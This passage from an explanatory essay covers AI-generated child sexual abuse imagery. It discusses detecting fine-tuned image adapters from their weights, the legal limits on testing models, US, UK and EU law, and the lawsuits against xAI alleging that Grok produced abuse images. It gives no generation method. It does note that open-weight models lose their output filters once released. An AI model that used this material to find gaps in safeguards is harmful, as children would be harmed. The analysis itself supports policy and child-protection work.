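Zewe reports this as "100 percent accuracy", which is true only of the CSAM adapters. The figure is the method's recall, or the share of targets it found, and a test with perfect recall can still raise false alarms. The method wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless adapters for two base models and 4.2% for the third. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of adapters for adult content, although Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that people had trained some of these on CSAM.

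The perfect recall is also uncertain because the test included few CSAM adapters. Detecting all 18 out of 18 is compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence. The limit is 8% for 34 out of 34 and 4% for 74 out of 74. These limits assume that future adapters resemble those tested. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution that their results do not show near-perfect detection in real use.

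False alarms would matter more on a large platform. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploaded adapters are specialized for CSAM and the method finds all of them. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 999 others, so about one flag in 11 would be correct. With a rate of 4.2%, about one in 43 would be correct. The method could still reduce the number of files that need attention from 100,000 to about 1,100 or 4,300, but a flag should lead to further investigation and cannot serve as proof.

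*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) goes further, presenting a method that infers an adapter's purpose from the numbers in its file, without running the model. In tests across several datasets and base models, the method identified the subjects of an adapter's training images.

Neither method tests the composition claim. Suriyakumar and colleagues define a harmful adapter as one fine-tuned directly on harmful material, and their classifier learns to recognize the changes this fine-tuning makes. If a base model can already combine lawful concepts into CSAM, it has that ability whichever adapter is attached, so the classifier cannot use the ability to tell harmful adapters from harmless ones. To train a similar classifier to detect the ability itself, researchers would need base models known to have it and others known to lack it, which they could establish only by testing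 what the models produce.

The published results support the claim that the method can identify many models that people have modified to generate CSAM. Lead author Vinith Suriyakumar made a broader claim to Zewe, that platforms and police can now test whether a model "is capable of generating CSAM".

### Who may test a model directly

Only direct testing could show what a base model can produce, and very few people in the United States are allowed to do it. According to Kale and colleagues, law enforcement agencies are allowed to generate CSAM to assess a model, but they might lack the money or technical expertise. They add that hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to hold abusive material and use it to train detection software, but not to test whether generative models can produce it.

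Companies have no such authority, so they test for the ingredients instead. Stability AI reports that it tested all its models with prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity during the year to April 2025, and found no CSAM-related problems in any of them. Such a test is most informative when the model fails to produce adult sexual content, because this suggests that one of the two ingredients is missing.

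Police can also test models before release. Stability AI says a British police unit that investigates online child abuse did this with Stable Diffusion 3 and could not generate any CSAM. How much this proves depends on the number and variety of the attempts. A hundred failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 3%. The result also doesn't cover versions that other people fine-tuned later.

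In November 2025, the UK government proposed extending such testing beyond the police. Its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would allow ministers to authorize AI developers and child-safety organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models can produce CSAM. The exemption would cover only the testers ministers choose, not researchers in general, and ministers would have to set conditions for handling any illegal images.

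Authorized testing could provide the first direct measurements of a base model's ability to produce CSAM, but it would not by itself show where that ability came from. To find out, testers would also need a model with carefully audited training data and, ideally, a similar model trained without one of the two lawful kinds of images. If only the model trained on both kinds produced CSAM, that would be strong evidence for composition.

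## Law and responsibility when each ingredient is lawful

If a model can produce CSAM after training only on lawful images, realistic abusive images can exist without anyone abusing a child to make them or the model. This matters most in the United States, where courts have allowed strict bans on CSAM because its production harms children. British law bans realistic abusive images however someone makes them. In the European Union, a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 requires developers to guard against output they could reasonably foresee.

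### How US law came to depend on harm in production

In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided whether the government may punish a person for keeping AI-generated CSAM at home. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the full opinion, including the court's review of the Supreme Court decisions behind its ruling.

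The Supreme Court has separate rules for obscenity and for CSAM. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Governments may ban the sale of obscene material, but *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) prevents them from punishing people merely for having it at home.

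*New York v. Ferber* (1982) allowed states to ban the sale of sexual depictions of children even when they are not obscene. The Court reasoned that making the material involves abuse, that circulating it adds to the child's injury, and that selling it gives people a financial motive to abuse more children. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession at home as well, because doing so could shrink the market.

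These reasons assume a real child. In 1996, Congress nevertheless banned images that only appear to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production" (quoted in Jankowicz, 2026, *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*).

The government had offered four other justifications, and the Court rejected each of them:

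- Offenders could use the images to groom children. The Court answered that the government may not ban material fit for adults because children might see it.
- The images could encourage viewers to abuse children. The Court found the connection too remote.
- A ban would help to eliminate the market for real CSAM. The Court thought that if computer images were just as good, they would drive out the real ones, because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child.
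- Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

The decision did not cover altered photographs of real children. The Court noted that these affect real children's interests, and nobody had challenged that part of the law.

Congress tried again in 2003 with an offence that covers any obscene picture of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, even if the child does not exist. The ban therefore depends on what the picture shows, regardless of how it was made. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit applied this law to obscene anime images and rejected the defence that no real child appeared in them. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

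### The ruling on possession at home

Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of minors, and with sending such images to a minor. The government conceded that the images do not depict an actual child and cannot be linked to one, according to Lee's (2026) opinion for the Seventh Circuit in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal.

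The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults, but the judges found that *Stanley* was based on the privacy of the home, regardless of what the material showed.

The government then repeated the four arguments from 2002. *Ashcroft* had left room for stronger evidence that such images lead to abuse, but prosecutors offered none. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. People convicted of possessing real CSAM have often committed other misconduct, but that does not show whether the images contributed to it.

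On the Seventh Circuit's reading, the law now looks like this:

| What the image shows | Producing or distributing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| A real child | Punishable | Punishable |
| No real child, obscene | Punishable under the 2003 law | Protected |
| No real child, not obscene | Protected | Protected |

El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil* reports that Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford policy fellow who has proposed a safe harbour for testers, reads the ruling as protecting possession at home but not producing an image, downloading it from someone else or taking it out of the house. People have to produce or obtain an image before they can keep it, so the protection may be of little practical use. It also doesn't cover safety researchers, who would have to generate the images and would normally do so at work.

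### Why the training data could matter to the courts

Two of the three judges, Lee and Joshua Kolar, added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. In the text on Law.co, they point out that researchers have found CSAM in a major training dataset. Demand for AI-generated images could therefore increase demand for real CSAM to train models, which would revive the concern about markets raised in *Osborne*. The judges left the point undecided because the record contained too little evidence.

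If models can generate CSAM only after training on real CSAM, a court could uphold a ban on AI-generated CSAM as a way to protect the children in the training data. That argument fails for a model that can generate it by combining what it learned from lawful images, and that model's output is closer to the computer-generated images in *Ashcroft*. Stronger evidence that models can do this would give developers more reason for caution, but it would also remove one of the government's better arguments for punishing possession.

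Jankowicz, an advocate who has been a victim of sexual deepfakes, argues that real children were "necessarily" used to make AI-generated CSAM. She cites the Stanford audit of LAION-5B, which found suspected CSAM in data used to train the model in Anderegg's case. Her argument is a serious objection to treating that model's images as victimless. But the audit could not establish whether the abusive images affected what the model can produce, and "necessarily" would be wrong for a model trained on clean data.

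A broader version of her argument could apply even to a clean model, because it still learns what children look like from photographs of real children. The law struck down in 2002 covered images made without using any real children, and someone could argue that training on family photographs uses them. But *Ferber* and *Osborne* concern children exploited in production, and an ordinary photograph records no exploitation. The Seventh Circuit did not consider this broader argument.

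### What survivors allege against xAI

On 26 August, one day after the Anderegg ruling, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse sued xAI, which developed the chatbot Grok. According to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*, the main allegations in *Doe v. xAI* are that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse, that Grok produced new CSAM with her likeness, and that xAI used Grok's images as further training material. The proposed class could include thousands of people.

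The complaint does not prove these allegations. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*, the plaintiff's lawyers point out that Grok's terms allow xAI to train on material posted to the social network X. Her images could have entered the training data that way, but the terms do not show that they did. A new image of her would not prove it either, because a user might have supplied an existing picture. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

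If she proves her claims, *Ashcroft* would be of little help to xAI, because the output would depict a real person and would have been made using a record of her abuse. But the case would then have little bearing on composition, because the model would have been trained on CSAM.

The plaintiffs in an older case in the same federal court also use the name Jane Doe. *Class Action Complaint* (Lamy and Baehr-Jones, 2026) began that case against xAI in March. Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, reports that an amended complaint adds Stability AI as a defendant and that the class covers people whose real childhood images users turned into sexual material. Annika Martin, a lawyer at the firm, alleges that both companies knew that models able to make explicit deepfakes of adults would be "equally capable" of producing CSAM.

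That goes well beyond Thorn's "may", and in the experiments with shapes, success with one pair of properties often did not carry over to another. But lawyers may not need to prove equal ability. They could argue that a company was careless because it should have expected its model to produce CSAM at least sometimes.

xAI has put responsibility on users. In July 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM. Virginia and Oregon later sued the company over what they describe as weak safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports that the developer, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, maintains that it tightened its protections promptly when it learned of the misuse.

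### Britain: an image that looks like a photograph

Under UK law, the legality of an indecent image of a child does not depend on how the image was made. In 1994, Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, whether made by computer or in any other way. Making or distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is an offence under that Act, and possessing one is an offence under a 1988 law. A 2009 law covers possession of some images that do not look like photographs, such as cartoons.

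Vicky Lankester, a London lawyer interviewed in an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, says the law makes no meaningful distinction between a photograph of a real child and a realistic image of a child who never existed. Another lawyer, Daniel Jackson, says it may be unclear which offence applies to images that are highly realistic but still recognizably artificial. He also notes that the courts have not directly tested a case about wholly fictional children. In the best-known prosecution, which ended in 2024 with an 18-year prison sentence, the offender had used the faces of real children.

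A guide to the offences, also on Mondaq, justifies treating both kinds of image alike by arguing that synthetic images increase demand and can lead offenders to target real children. The US Supreme Court rejected similar arguments, but Parliament could act on them without having to satisfy the First Amendment.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds offences for AI tools specifically designed or adapted to generate CSAM, for manuals on using AI to produce it, and for websites that facilitate its distribution. The first offence clearly covers a model fine-tuned to generate CSAM. It probably does not cover a general-purpose model trained on lawful pictures of children and lawful adult pornography, even if the model can combine them, because nobody designed it for that purpose. Jackson expects the boundary to blur, since many models can produce both lawful and unlawful material.

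### Europe: output a developer could foresee

The EU's new rule covers more of ordinary model development. This amendment to the AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). It took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

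According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems designed to produce such material, as well as systems whose abusive output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" if they lack reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. Paul Weiss, another law firm, concludes that providers of general-purpose image models can violate the ban, and advises them to prioritize filtering training data and checking prompts and outputs.

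A developer could therefore violate the ban with a model trained entirely on lawful images. The rule does not require data separation, and a hosted service might comply by screening users' requests and the model's outputs. Open-weight models lose this screening on release, and child filtering gave them no lasting protection. It is unclear which safeguards a regulator would accept as effective for these models.

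Developers may also struggle to establish what their models can reproduce, because testing for CSAM is generally illegal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, which makes conduct punishable only if the person had no legal right to engage in it. Such a defence might protect testing in countries that authorize it.

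Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. EU lawmakers have also provisionally agreed to make it a crime to design or adapt AI systems specifically to produce CSAM, which is closer to the British approach.

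### Who is responsible for the combination?

Some people place the wrong in the abusive image and its use, and hold the person who asked for it responsible. They argue that pictures of consenting adults do not become harmful because a model might combine them with something else. Otherwise, family photographs, the other ingredient, would be harmful too. xAI's lawsuit against its user follows this reasoning. *Ashcroft* also gives it some support, because the Court held that speech cannot be banned merely because it tends to encourage crime.

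The opposing view accepts that each kind of picture is harmless on its own but objects to the developer's decision to put both in one training set. A warehouse owner who stores two safe chemicals side by side, knowing they can react, is responsible for the arrangement even though neither chemical is defective. In the same way, a developer who can foresee the combination is responsible for pairing the data.

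The comparison with chemicals, which react without help, leaves out the user. Someone usually has to ask a model for an abusive image, and asking is a serious wrong. The user's guilt weakens the case against the developer but does not defeat it, because both can be responsible for the same harm and the developer can predict that some users will try. If a model produced CSAM in response to an innocent prompt, the user would not be guilty, and only the developer could be held responsible.

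A developer's responsibility depends largely on what it could have known. The companies that signed Thorn's commitments in 2024 promised to address this specific risk, so they cannot plausibly claim they were unaware of it. They may not know how large the risk is, however, because no one has published a direct measurement.

A formula from US negligence law helps to separate the points in dispute. Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a person is careless if a precaution would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, this becomes

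B < (P₁ − P₀) · L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the harm, and P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of that harm without and with the precaution. For sexual images of children, L is very large, so even a small reduction in probability can justify a considerable burden. But a precaution that barely changes the probability is hard to justify even when the harm is this severe. A developer might therefore be right to reject child filtering for a model that users can easily modify, but that wouldn't justify releasing the model with no effective protection.

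The two camps can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to count in the formula. Someone who thinks the user's choice breaks the chain of responsibility will leave the user's crimes out of the developer's L, so better measurements of composition would not resolve the disagreement.

### Does a wholly synthetic image have a victim?

Many AI-generated images have real victims, although some people defend private possession of synthetic images by saying that they have none. When someone sexualizes a photograph of a real child, that child is a victim even if nobody touched them, and may fear for years that the images will resurface. The plaintiffs in the March lawsuit describe this kind of harm.

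Composition widens the group of children this could affect. A model that has learned a particular child's face from ordinary pictures may be able to combine that face with sexual content. Studies of imitation suggest that this requires several images of the same person, so the danger is greater for child actors, or for children whose families post many photographs, than for a child who appears in the data once. A picture generated from text alone could also resemble a real child by coincidence. The child would probably never find out, but people who knew the child might recognize the face.

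Survivors of past abuse face a different injury. The plaintiff in *Doe v. xAI* still receives notifications through an FBI programme when images of her abuse surface, and her lawyers allege that each new image causes further harm. The reasoning in *Ferber* about lasting records of abuse extends naturally to new images of the same person, but not to an image that depicts no survivor and comes from a model trained on data without abuse images.

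Realistic synthetic images can hinder investigations even if the model never trained on CSAM and the images resemble no one. Police may have to spend time looking for a child who does not exist, while children who need help wait. In the separate opinion on the Anderegg case, Lee and Kolar cite a warning from NCMEC that synthetic images strain resources in this way. They also cite concerns that offenders make photographs of real abuse look computer-generated to avoid detection.

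*Ashcroft* rejected this harm as a legal reason to ban synthetic images, but the harm can still be real. Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas both warned in 2002 that better technology could make the problem much worse. The harm is to children in general, however, and a single image that stays on a private computer may add nothing to it unless the police find the image.

The claim is therefore strongest for an image that shows no identifiable child, comes from a model trained without CSAM, and never leaves its owner's home. Lankester argues that no harm can come to a child who does not exist, and thinks British law should distinguish such images from photographs of real abuse. Evan Lenow, head of the Southern Baptist Convention's public-policy arm, disagrees in Pathway's *Ruling gives AI-generated child porn a constitutional loophole* (2026). He argues that it should not matter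 whether an image shows a real person, because people who make and view these images intend to believe they are real. His objection concerns what the viewer wants, so it applies even when there is no victim. But it is harder to turn into US law, because under *Stanley* the government cannot punish private possession for its effect on the owner's mind.

### Different reasons to leave out adult content

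Developers may exclude adult sexual content from training data for different reasons, which lead to different policies. One developer may be concerned about child safety, because a model trained on both adult sexual content and images of children could combine them. This concern doesn't depend on believing that pornography is bad for the people who watch it or appear in it. Another developer may think such content is harmful in itself, for example because it degrades people, and a third may be making a product for schools or offices.

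| Reason | Does it apply to a model trained only on adults? | What could satisfy it without excluding the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | No, if the filter for children works well | Removing children from the data, training separate models, or reliably blocking the combination |
| Harm in the content itself | Yes | Nothing, if the objection is to all such content |
| Unsuited to the product | Yes, if customers do not want it | Screening prompts and outputs |

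US law contains a similar division. *Ferber* permits bans because of harm to children, while obscenity law judges material by its offensiveness and lack of value. A policymaker who cites child safety is making an argument like *Ferber*'s, and has to show that keeping pornography and images of children in one training set increases the danger. If authorized tests found that models never combine the two, the child-safety argument would no longer apply, but a moral objection to pornography would be unaffected.

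Lack of consent is also a good reason to remove some pictures from training data. A dataset collected from the web may contain intimate pictures of adults who never agreed to their publication, let alone to their use in training. This reason would not apply to pictures that adults had knowingly licensed for training.

Confusing these reasons can lead to the wrong safeguard. A company that only wants to keep nudity out of an office product may train on both kinds of images and block sexual results on its website. This meets the company's aim, but if it later releases the model's parameters, users will receive the model without the website's filter.
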